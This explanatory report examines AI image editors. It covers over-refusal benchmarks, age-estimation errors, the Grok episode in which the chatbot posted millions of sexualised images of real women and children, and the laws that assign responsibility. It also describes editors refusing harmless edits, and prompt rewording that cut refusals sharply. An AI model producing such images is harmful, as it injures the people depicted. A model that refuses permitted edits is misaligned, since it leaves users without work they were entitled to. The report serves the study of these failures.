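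In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) asked six editors, including Nano Banana, to change hair, add hats and glasses or turn the head in about 1,000 celebrity photos. For every 100 instructions, the editors made an average of 25 extra changes, such as recolouring hair when the user wanted a new style. They made more of these changes to photos of men and older people. The study measured whether the edit worked, whether the person stayed recognisable and what else changed, so it doesn't show how often the editors refused.

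Researchers have practical reasons to prefer editors without company filters. After an OpenAI-based service refused a celebrity photo, *VisualErase* used only software run on local machines, which also made it possible to hold the random settings constant and repeat the results exactly. If other researchers make the same choice, the research will include many measurements of picture quality but few of refusals.

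### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

Cheng and colleagues built the largest test of over-refusal in text-to-image generation. They started with harmless requests that language models were likely to refuse and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image requests. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote new prompts because the existing ones were too mild or too silly to provoke a refusal.

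Gemini then removed prompts it classified as harmful. People checked 100 prompts in each of the nine categories, and in every category more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed were harmless. Finally, the researchers ran each prompt eight times through an open model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often enough, which left 4,600 prompts. For the unsafe set, Gemini rewrote 1,800 of these as harmful requests, and 1,785 remained after a similar check.

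The researchers tested five services on 200 harmless prompts per category, or 100 for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, which they checked by hand. The table gives refusal rates as percentages. A "safe outcome" means the service either refused or produced a harmless picture.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, developer access | DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
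| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy of organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
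| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average, harmless prompts | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| Average, unsafe prompts | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| Safe outcomes, unsafe prompts | 57.5 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 19.5 |

These rates are far too high to apply to ordinary requests, since the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. The services tested are also old. The comparisons between them are more useful. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% of harmless prompts sent through developer access and 51.7% in ChatGPT. For prompts about individuals' privacy, the rates were 7.5% and 88%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter policies in ChatGPT because of its broad public audience. A test through developer access, like the one in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, may therefore be a poor guide to what a parent meets in the consumer app.

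Services that handled unsafe prompts better also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that safety and over-refusal always rose together. But DALL-E 3 with developer access refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and still had safe outcomes on more of the unsafe ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its text filter, which uses a language model to read the whole request.

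Some refusals did not improve safety. In the "illegal activities" category, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones. In one of the study's examples, a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while a realistic scene of people plotting the same routes in a warehouse was allowed.

The researchers also had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts to sound less suspicious. It either added a safe context, such as education, or swapped the sensitive words for milder ones. The swaps often changed what the user had asked for.

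| Category | Rewrites that kept the meaning | Imagen 3 refusals | ChatGPT refusals | FLUX1.1 Pro refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

ChatGPT's refusals nearly disappeared, but more than half of the rewrites about illegal activities no longer meant the same thing as the originals.

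An earlier study, *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024), suggests that an unflattering description of a person can be enough to get an image censored. The researchers wrote 161 prompts about people who may face stigma, mostly asking for a "hyperrealistic" picture, and sent each one to five image generators. The generators censored 24% of the 805 attempts. Among the prompts about physical appearance, "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person" were censored most often. Retouchers often work on skin and weight, so a similar filter could block harmless edits. But many of the study's prompts were about artistic nudity, so the 24% isn't a rate for ordinary portraits.

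Riccio and colleagues also found that Microsoft's image creator sometimes returned blurred pictures or fewer pictures than usual, which a user might not recognise as moderation.

### Repairing a picture instead of blocking it

SafeEditor changes a finished picture that breaks the content policy, whereas a safety check would normally withhold the whole picture. It takes the prompt and the picture, describes what breaks the policy, and produces a version with as few changes as possible. It then checks the new version and repeats the process until it finds nothing left to fix.

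Zhang and colleagues tested SafeEditor and four conventional filters on pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 made from the OVERT prompts. The conventional filters wrongly flagged between 0.83% and 31.42% of the safe cases, compared with 0.13% for SafeEditor.

The comparison favors SafeEditor because it used a looser definition of a mistake for SafeEditor than for the filters. A filter made a mistake whenever it flagged something safe, but SafeEditor made one only if it still rejected a safe picture after three rounds of editing. Needlessly altering a harmless picture and then accepting the result didn't count. The best filter, at 0.83%, did nearly as well on this measure, although a filter can score well by flagging very little.

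The researchers also used an older generator and harmful prompts to compare two methods: repairing pictures after they are generated and changing prompts beforehand. SafeEditor, which repairs pictures, raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4%, while a score for how well the pictures matched the prompts fell slightly, from 33.6 to 32.6. With PromptGuard, which changes prompts, 96.9% of pictures were safe, but the match score fell to 25.1. SafeEditor can evidently make smaller corrections because it looks at the picture first.

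The idea is harder to apply to a real photo. SafeEditor can put a jacket on an invented woman without misrepresenting anyone, but covering up the children in the beach photo would falsify the picture the parent wanted to save. A version for restorers would need to correct only what the editor had invented, such as the patch of fabric under a scratch, and leave the rest alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test uploaded photos, so nobody knows how well that would work.

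### How well software judges age

OpenAI's classifier labelled many adults as children, and companies that sell age checks have the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that these companies submit voluntarily. Its first round, in 2024, covered six algorithms and found wide differences between them.

One of NIST's tests of age-estimation software uses a rule like that of a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, although the legal limit is 18. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) defines a false positive in this test as judging a person aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take 1 percentage point. An image editor that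 made this error would let a child's photo through.

The opposite error, classifying an adult as too young, blocks the adult's selfie. Biometric Update gives false negative rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men for an algorithm from the company Entrust. It doesn't define the term, but a false negative in a test like this would normally be this kind of error. The rate for men was about twice the rate for women, although both were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

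A seven-year margin is justified because age estimates can be off by years. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the leading algorithm in a 2024 round was off by about 2.75 years on average. The table shows what an average error of that size could mean near age 18. Its figures are only illustrative because they assume that errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

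| True age | Share judged under 18 | Share judged under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% | Over 99% |
| 19 | 39% | 96% |
| 22 | 12% | 81% |
| 25 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 7% |

An editor with a cutoff of 18 would treat 28% of 16-year-olds as adults and 39% of 19-year-olds as children. Moving the cutoff to 25 would block almost every 16-year-old but also four in five 22-year-olds, and most of the burden would fall on people in their early twenties.

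Real software probably makes more large mistakes than a bell curve predicts. Under the table's assumptions, software would judge about 0.4% of people aged 14 to 17 to be over 25, but the lowest rate in NIST's May 2026 results was about four times that.

Accuracy also varies with a person's origin, though the gaps seem to be shrinking. In the May 2026 results, the company Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST highlights a result in yellow. Another company, Cognitec, also reduced its errors for East African women.

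Family photos may be harder for software than the ones NIST uses, which include visa pictures, mugshots and border-crossing photos. A face in the back row of a 1950s school photograph may be only a few pixels wide. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST now breaks down errors by the number of pixels between the eyes, which should help show how well software handles small faces. But NIST measures this on mugshots, which don't have the fading, creases and sepia of old prints.

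None of these tests directly measures the classifiers in image editors. Hanaoka and colleagues' August 2025 list of algorithms includes none from OpenAI, Google or Adobe. NIST's results show roughly what good age-estimation software can do, but an editor's classifier could be better or worse.

### Nudity filters and women's photos

Tests of age estimation compare men and women, but the tests of image generators and editors don't show whether nudity filters rate women's photos as more sexual than similar photos of men. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* groups its sexual-content images by whether they are safe or unsafe, not by the sex of the person shown. Riccio and colleagues included ten prompts on reproduction and women's health, but a prompt about breastfeeding has no male equivalent.

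Complaints don't establish whether a person's sex affects refusals. One Photoshop user who couldn't replace a woman's low-cut top had the same trouble with a man's tank top. A direct test would use photos of men and women in the same pose, with the same amount of skin showing, and request the same harmless edit for each. If the editor refused the women's photos more often, the person's sex would be the most likely explanation.

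### The missing test

No published benchmark seems to measure refusals of harmless edits to family photos, or how refusals vary with the age of the people pictured. The closest test is the set of 200 everyday photos in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. Most of the methods needed for a better test already exist.

A basic test would pair a harmless request with an abusive one on the same photo. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for possible and impossible edits in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*. They gave each of 900 images two closely related instructions, only one of which the editor could carry out. Pairing shows whether an editor can tell the two requests apart, because an editor that always refuses or never refuses fails half the test. The researchers also trained a model that refused 93.0% of the impossible requests in their benchmark and only 0.8% of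 the possible ones. Abusive requests may be harder to spot than impossible ones.

Consent doesn't make every pairing acceptable. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a test of defences against software that undresses people in photos, rules out real photographs and uses AI-generated adults, because the procedure could harm a real person even if they had agreed to it. AI-generated images should work here too, since Gemini and OpenAI's model treated them almost identically to human-made images in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, with differences of less than 2 percentage points. Researchers shouldn't send any abusive requests involving images of children, because an editor that failed to refuse could produce CSAM.

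| Photos | Harmless edits | Abusive edits |
|---|---|---|
| Real adults who have consented | Yes | Only non-sexual ones they have agreed to, such as a faked arrest |
| AI-generated adults | Yes | Yes, including requests to undress them |
| Real children, with consent | Yes | Never |
| AI-generated children | Yes | Never |

Adults could donate photos of themselves as children. They can consent for themselves, and many of the photos would be the faded prints that people want to restore. Parents could supply recent photos of their children, ideally with the children's agreement.

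A test of what triggers refusals should change one thing at a time. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a set of 128 unsafe images, each paired with a nearly identical version from which an AI editor had removed the harmful content. The same method could swap a swimsuit for a dress in a family photo, or change brown hair to grey, as a volunteer on Adobe's forum did informally.

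Researchers should run each request at least five times, in the consumer app as well as through developer access. People should check at least a sample of the finished pictures for soft erasure and altered faces. The researchers would need the companies' agreement beforehand. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney hard to test because repeated flagged prompts could get them banned. Testing with photos of children could bring more serious consequences.

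Researchers need about 435 photos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 10%. Comparing four age groups (children, teenagers, adults under 25 and older adults), each split by sex, would require about 3,500 photos. Comparing skin tones within each group would take several times as many. Repeating a request with the same photo shows how consistent the editor is, but it can't replace testing a larger variety of photos.

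Running five harmless instructions five times each on every one of those photos would take about 87,000 requests. At the prices in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, that would cost about $3,400 with Gemini and less than $1,000 with OpenAI's model. Finding thousands of people willing to donate their family photos would probably cost much more.

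## The misuse that refusals are meant to prevent

An image editor that can repair scratched clothing in a photo can also remove the clothing. If the photo shows a child, the result may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Abusers can use an ordinary picture from a birthday party or a beach, which makes the victim a real child whom classmates and relatives may recognise. Some image generators can also produce CSAM of an invented child from a text prompt, without a family photo.

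Non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without their consent) depends even more on ordinary photos. The abuser wants viewers to recognise the victim, so a selfie or profile picture is an obvious starting point. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans some AI systems that make such pictures. It describes the pictures as sexual violence and notes that women are the main victims.

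An edited photo can be used to harass someone without showing nudity. Someone could edit a neighbour's selfie to show an arrest, or a classmate's photo to show a bloody injury. Fraudsters also use altered likenesses, often of famous people. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* describes advertisements with AI-made or manipulated content in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. Refusing to edit family photos would do little to stop these ads, because press pictures of celebrities are easy to find. A family photo would be more useful for a scam aimed at the family itself, such as one that uses a fake picture of a grandson in hospital.

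Most of this abuse is unlikely to involve a faded print from the 1960s, but a classifier that only labels the photo "child" can't take that into account.

### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

The largest documented case involved xAI's Grok. Users could ask the chatbot to alter pictures through its account on X, the social network that xAI owned. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

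Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Journalists and two research groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, which investigates how platforms' algorithms behave, studied an earlier period. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports AI Forensics' findings.

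| | *The New York Times* | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Material examined | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | 20,000 images, out of about 4.6 million | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok |
| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample | Google's Gemini judged age |
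| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone | People in "minimal attire" |
| Result | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 65%, or about 3 million | 53% |
| Minors | No figure | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 overall | 2% appeared to be 18 or younger |

Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million probably exists because the researchers counted different things. The *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH included men and children, and treated a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. This definition is much wider than the legal definition of CSAM. A restored copy of the beach photo could count as a sexualised image of children, though few of Grok's images were likely to be that innocent, given what users were requesting.

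CCDH's estimate for children is also less exact than it looks. The estimate of 3 million is based on 12,995 images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which is enough for a firm percentage. The estimate of 23,000 for children is based on only 101. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about who was a child could widen that range. Vergnolle (2026) overstates CCDH's finding in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* by writing of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

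The totals also don't show how many victims there were. Grok may have altered one person's photo many times, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH didn't assess whether people had consented. Some users presumably altered pictures of themselves, as Musk had. Even if half the images in the *Times*'s lower figure were harmless, Grok would still have posted about 900,000 harmful sexualised images of women in nine days.

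On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which cut the volume substantially. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app or website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people after the change.

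xAI therefore chose a restriction on what the finished picture showed. It didn't announce a ban on editing faces or photos of children.

### What regulators have done about X

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports that the investigation concerns X's duties under the Online Safety Act to assess the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, take steps to prevent it, and remove such content quickly once it knew about it. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

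Nine months later, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October, drawing partly on Reuters. It also reported findings that Grok had still been generating sexualised images even when users said the people shown hadn't consented. Ofcom narrowed its case to focus on illegal content and complaints after X fixed problems with its age checks for pornography. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making any final ruling against the company.

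The European Commission has moved slowly too. In January it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, was still open on 3 December. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, but most of these images were made later.

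Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If those accounts are right, the episode had more to do with a company neglecting basic precautions than with the difficulty of telling harmless edits from abusive ones.

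### What the abuse statistics count

Outside the Grok episode, most public figures concern CSAM, and the organisations that publish them count different things.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts viewed each video and judged it illegal under UK law. A change in where they searched may explain some of the increase, but is very unlikely to explain all of it. The count doesn't show which tools made the videos or how many started from a family photo.

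The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which gets most of its reports from technology companies, received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning data it collected to train AI models. Those reports mainly concern abuse material already on the internet, so the increase does not show a similar rise in people using AI to abuse children. They also provide very little information about image editors.

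OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same months of 2024. This figure is more relevant because OpenAI runs an image editor, but it covers much more than editing. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company reports both uploads and requests. Some users uploaded CSAM and asked ChatGPT to describe it, while others uploaded it during sexual role-play. OpenAI doesn't separate these cases from attempts to sexualise an ordinary photo. ChatGPT's growth and better detection could also account for part of the rise.

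In its guidance to developers, OpenAI lists image generation and editing among the features that expose a product to greater risk. It recommends several layers of detection, human review of serious cases and limits on repeated attempts.

### What editors do when nothing stops them

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) measured in *VETO* how easily two current open-weight editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, carry out harmful requests, which none of those counts measures. They ran the editors on their own computers, without a commercial service's filters.

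The researchers made 300 pictures with AI, to avoid harming any real person's reputation, and paired each with one editing instruction. A third of the requested edits were ordinary, a third would defame the person shown and a third involved graphic violence. Human raters and Gemini separately judged whether each edit had succeeded. Gemini counted an edit as a failure if it didn't follow the instruction, no longer looked like the same person or looked unconvincing.

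| Editor and judge | Ordinary edits | Defamatory edits | Violent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, human raters | 94% | 92% | 81% |
| FLUX.2, Gemini | 91% | 75% | 77% |
| FIBO-Edit, human raters | 94% | 56% | 67% |
| FIBO-Edit, Gemini | 82% | 47% | 45% |

Human raters judged FLUX.2 almost as good at defamatory edits as at ordinary ones. FIBO-Edit did worse on harmful requests, most likely because it lacked the ability. The researchers suggest that defamatory edits are easier to spoil because the person must remain recognisable.

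Commercial safeguards make a large difference by comparison, since Google's and OpenAI's systems refused most harmful instructions in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. The two studies used different pictures and instructions, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure the size of that difference.

The VETO study includes no sexual edits, so it doesn't cover the abuse that companies worry about most. It does show that a determined abuser has alternatives. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight editor privately, where no company can refuse the request, and can give it any child's photo that ChatGPT declines to edit.

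This is why the researchers were testing a defence that doesn't depend on the editor's maker. It adds faint noise to a picture before the owner shares it, which disrupts later attempts to edit it. At the setting they chose for FLUX.2, the success rate for defamatory edits fell from 92% to 1%. But the protection is much less reliable after the processing that social networks routinely apply to pictures. The noise would also hinder a relative who wanted to restore the picture.

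### Who the law holds responsible

Creating or possessing CSAM is a crime in the United States, even when it is made with AI. A separate federal law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it. They don't have to search for it, but most large companies do. A very large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones, and the law largely protects companies from lawsuits over good-faith reports. Companies therefore have good reason to report pictures they are unsure about. This may help explain the closed Google accounts, but the reporting law doesn't require anyone to refuse a harmless edit.

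The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, mainly concerns publication. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A company that only makes an editor and returns the picture privately to the user has no removal duty under the Act. X had more legal exposure because Grok was posting its pictures to a social network.

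The EU now places responsibility directly on an editor's maker. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers both selling and using such a system. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

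William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a maker breaks the law if its system is intended to produce this material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. A general-purpose editor isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it. The regulation's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Because the guide advises companies to keep evidence that their safeguards work, a cautious company might prefer a blanket ban on editing children's photos, which is easier to document than a judgement about each edit.

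The European Union's new ban exempts clothing try-on apps that expose no intimate parts, and even some edits to pictures of adults that are already intimate, such as changing the background or brightness. It also excludes partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it would probably not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of women. For children, the ban relies on the EU's existing definition of CSAM, which concerns sexually explicit conduct and sexual depictions of a child's genitals. Removing scratches from a photo of children in swimsuits falls well outside that definition.

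Private individuals who misuse an editor mostly answer to national criminal law, because the AI Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal use. The European Commission said in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

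British law has put more of the burden on users and platforms. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Online Safety Act covers services on which people encounter illegal content, and Ofcom said early in 2026 that it couldn't use the Act to investigate the creation of illegal images by the stand-alone Grok service. In January, ministers said they would also outlaw undressing tools themselves through the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

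| Law | Maker of the editor | Person using it | Platform showing the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report CSAM | Must report apparent CSAM it knows about, if it runs an online service | No reporting duty, but making or possessing CSAM is a crime | Must report apparent CSAM it knows about |
| US Take It Down Act | No removal duty for making an editor | Criminal liability for publishing | Must remove within 48 hours of a valid request |
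| EU AI Act ban | Liable if the system is intended for abuse, or if abuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Businesses liable for deliberate use; individuals mostly under national law | Covered by the Digital Services Act instead |
| UK Online Safety Act | Liable only if it also runs a service the Act covers | No liability under these duties | Must assess risks, prevent illegal content and remove it |
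| UK offence of creating intimate images | Not its main target | Criminal liability for creating or requesting | Not its main target |

Companies that make image editors can also face private lawsuits. Vergnolle cites a complaint accusing xAI of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails" and a separate accusation that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. A jury's view of what counts as standard could affect every company that offers an image editor.

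These laws can't fully explain the refusals that families report. OpenAI's and Adobe's restrictions on children's photos predate the EU's ban. None of the laws in the table requires a company to refuse ordinary repairs to a child's photo.

### From the size of the harm to a broad ban

The misuse of Grok shows what can happen when an image editor lacks working safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence for refusing every edit to a child's photo. Users asked for nudity, bikinis and sexual poses. A well-enforced ban on sexualising real people would have stopped those requests while still letting a parent remove scratches from a photo.

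The figures also don't show what share of uploads is abusive. CCDH's 65% comes from a public craze on one network, so it can't be used to estimate the share on ChatGPT or Firefly. The reports to NCMEC are counts, with no total number of edits to compare them to. A million abusive requests a week to OpenAI's models would be horrifying, but it would be only about one request in 3,000, since the models make more than 3 billion images a week.

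A ban on all edits to children's photos helps only with abuse that the narrower checks would miss. Suppose abusers try 1,000 times to sexualise photos of children, and an editor's checks for sexual content stop 980 of the attempts. A ban enforced by a classifier that recognises 97% of children, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would stop about 19 of the remaining 20. If the sexual-content checks stopped only 800, the ban would stop about 194 of the remaining 200. Both results assume that the two checks fail independently. Some of the people blocked would also move to other software.

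Companies can't easily find out which of those cases is closer to the truth. OpenAI could test how well Sora 2 blocked sexual content using real adults' likenesses, but it says it can't run the same test with children because US law forbids testing a model with CSAM, even simulated material. This is the best argument for a broad ban, since a second barrier makes sense when a company can't measure how often its narrow safeguard fails and each failure could harm a real child. A broad ban also stops non-sexual cruelty that a nudity check would miss, such as a bully's edit of a classmate's photo.

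OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the number of abusive attempts, and the number that got through, before and after it opened Sora to photos of children. That comparison would be better evidence of what the ban had prevented than any of the totals above, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

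## Weighing blocked family photos against prevented abuse

Companies have to decide which edits to block without knowing how much abuse each restriction prevents. They can still compare the mistake of letting an abuser through with the mistake of turning an honest user away.

### When to block a request

Let p be the chance that a request is abusive, H the harm if an abusive edit succeeds, and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pH, because the harm occurs only if the request is abusive. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because the loss occurs only if the request is harmless. A company that wants the lowest expected cost should block when

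pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently, p > B/(B + H).

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so neither needs a value in money. Suppose sexualising one child's photo does as much harm as blocking 10,000 harmless edits. This ratio is invented, and reasonable people could put it much higher or lower. The threshold would then be 1 in 10,001, meaning that a company that accepted this ratio would turn away up to 10,000 honest parents to stop one abuser.

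The calculation so far assumes that every abusive request that gets through succeeds, but a later check may still block the edited image. OpenAI's image check for ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught 87.3% of forbidden pictures in standard mode. If a later check stops the same share of abusive edits, 12.7% of H remains and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,271. The rate for sexualised edits of children's photos could be quite different, because the 87.3% figure covers all of OpenAI's policy areas, including violence and politics.

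OpenAI also reported that its prompt and image checks together caught 96.1%. A company deciding how strict to make its prompt check shouldn't use that figure to estimate how much of what the prompt check misses would be caught later, because the figure includes what the prompt check itself caught.

| H as a multiple of B (invented) | Threshold with no later check | Threshold if a later check stops 87.3% |
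|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 128 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 1,271 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 | 1 in 12,701 |

Lowering the threshold of the invented classifier in the opening section from 0.7 to 0.5 blocked 39 more harmless edits for each extra abusive edit it stopped. That change is worthwhile if H is more than 39 times B, which is easy to accept when the abuse is sexual and the victim is a child. For a mocking edit of an adult's selfie, H might be only 20 times B, and the company should keep the threshold at 0.7. A single threshold for every kind of abuse will therefore be too loose for some kinds and too strict for others.

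Real editors make different tradeoffs too. On the 200 everyday photos in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Gemini refused 3.6% of harmless edits and 88.8% of harmful ones, while OpenAI's model refused 0.7% and 68.5%. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, Gemini blocked 29 more harmless edits and 203 more harmful ones. If H is 100 times B, Gemini's strictness is worthwhile when there's at least one harmful request for every 700 harmless ones. The study's harmful instructions were general, such as adding unsafe elements to a picture, so 100 may be a better ratio of H to B for them than 10,000.

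### Why the request matters as much as the photo

An editor that checks only whether a photo shows a child has to use the same p for every edit. The next table uses invented figures to show how much worse this is than also considering the instruction. It assumes that one in 1,000 requests to edit a child's photo is abusive and that abusers ask for different edits than honest users do.

| Request | Share of honest requests | Share of abusive requests | Chance that the request is abusive |
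|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit to a child's photo | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Remove the scratches" | 5% | 0.1% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Change the child's clothes | 1% | 20% | About 1 in 51 |

If H is 10,000 times B, the company should allow the repair and block the change of clothes, with or without a later check. Both decisions stay the same for any ratio between about 400 and 50,000, so the company doesn't need a precise value for H. An editor that ignored the instruction would put p at 1 in 1,000 for both requests and refuse both.

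In this example, blocking changes of clothes still turns away about 50 honest parents for each abuser, including some who only want to replace a muddy football shirt. A system that could distinguish "a clean shirt" from "a smaller swimsuit" would refuse far fewer of these parents.

The instruction alone isn't enough to judge a request either. If the uploaded picture is CSAM, removing the scratches produces a better copy of abuse material. For this reason, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* treats refusing to improve an unsafe picture as an advantage, though it calls the question debatable.

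The editors in that study seemed to rely heavily on wording. OpenAI's model refused every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, even though a moderation tool gave both instructions the same score. The researchers suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. If so, the check could miss an abuser who avoids those words and block an innocent parent who uses one.

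### The case for refusing broadly

The person requesting an edit usually isn't the one its misuse would harm. A child in a photo can't object to an edit and may not learn of it until classmates have seen the result. Adults also object to losing control of their images. Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* reports that Meta withdrew a feature for generating AI images with other people's likenesses after furious complaints from users. Nikki Lilly, who has a facial difference, told the magazine how it feels when strangers use AI to "fix" her face. A filter would probably classify that edit as ordinary retouching.

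But a broad ban blocks many edits that the people pictured wouldn't mind. Removing a scratch from the sky in a beach photo does nothing to the children in it, and the person asking may be one of those children sixty years later. Concern for third parties is a good reason to examine how an edit affects them, but it supports refusing every edit only if the company can't tell harmful edits from harmless ones.

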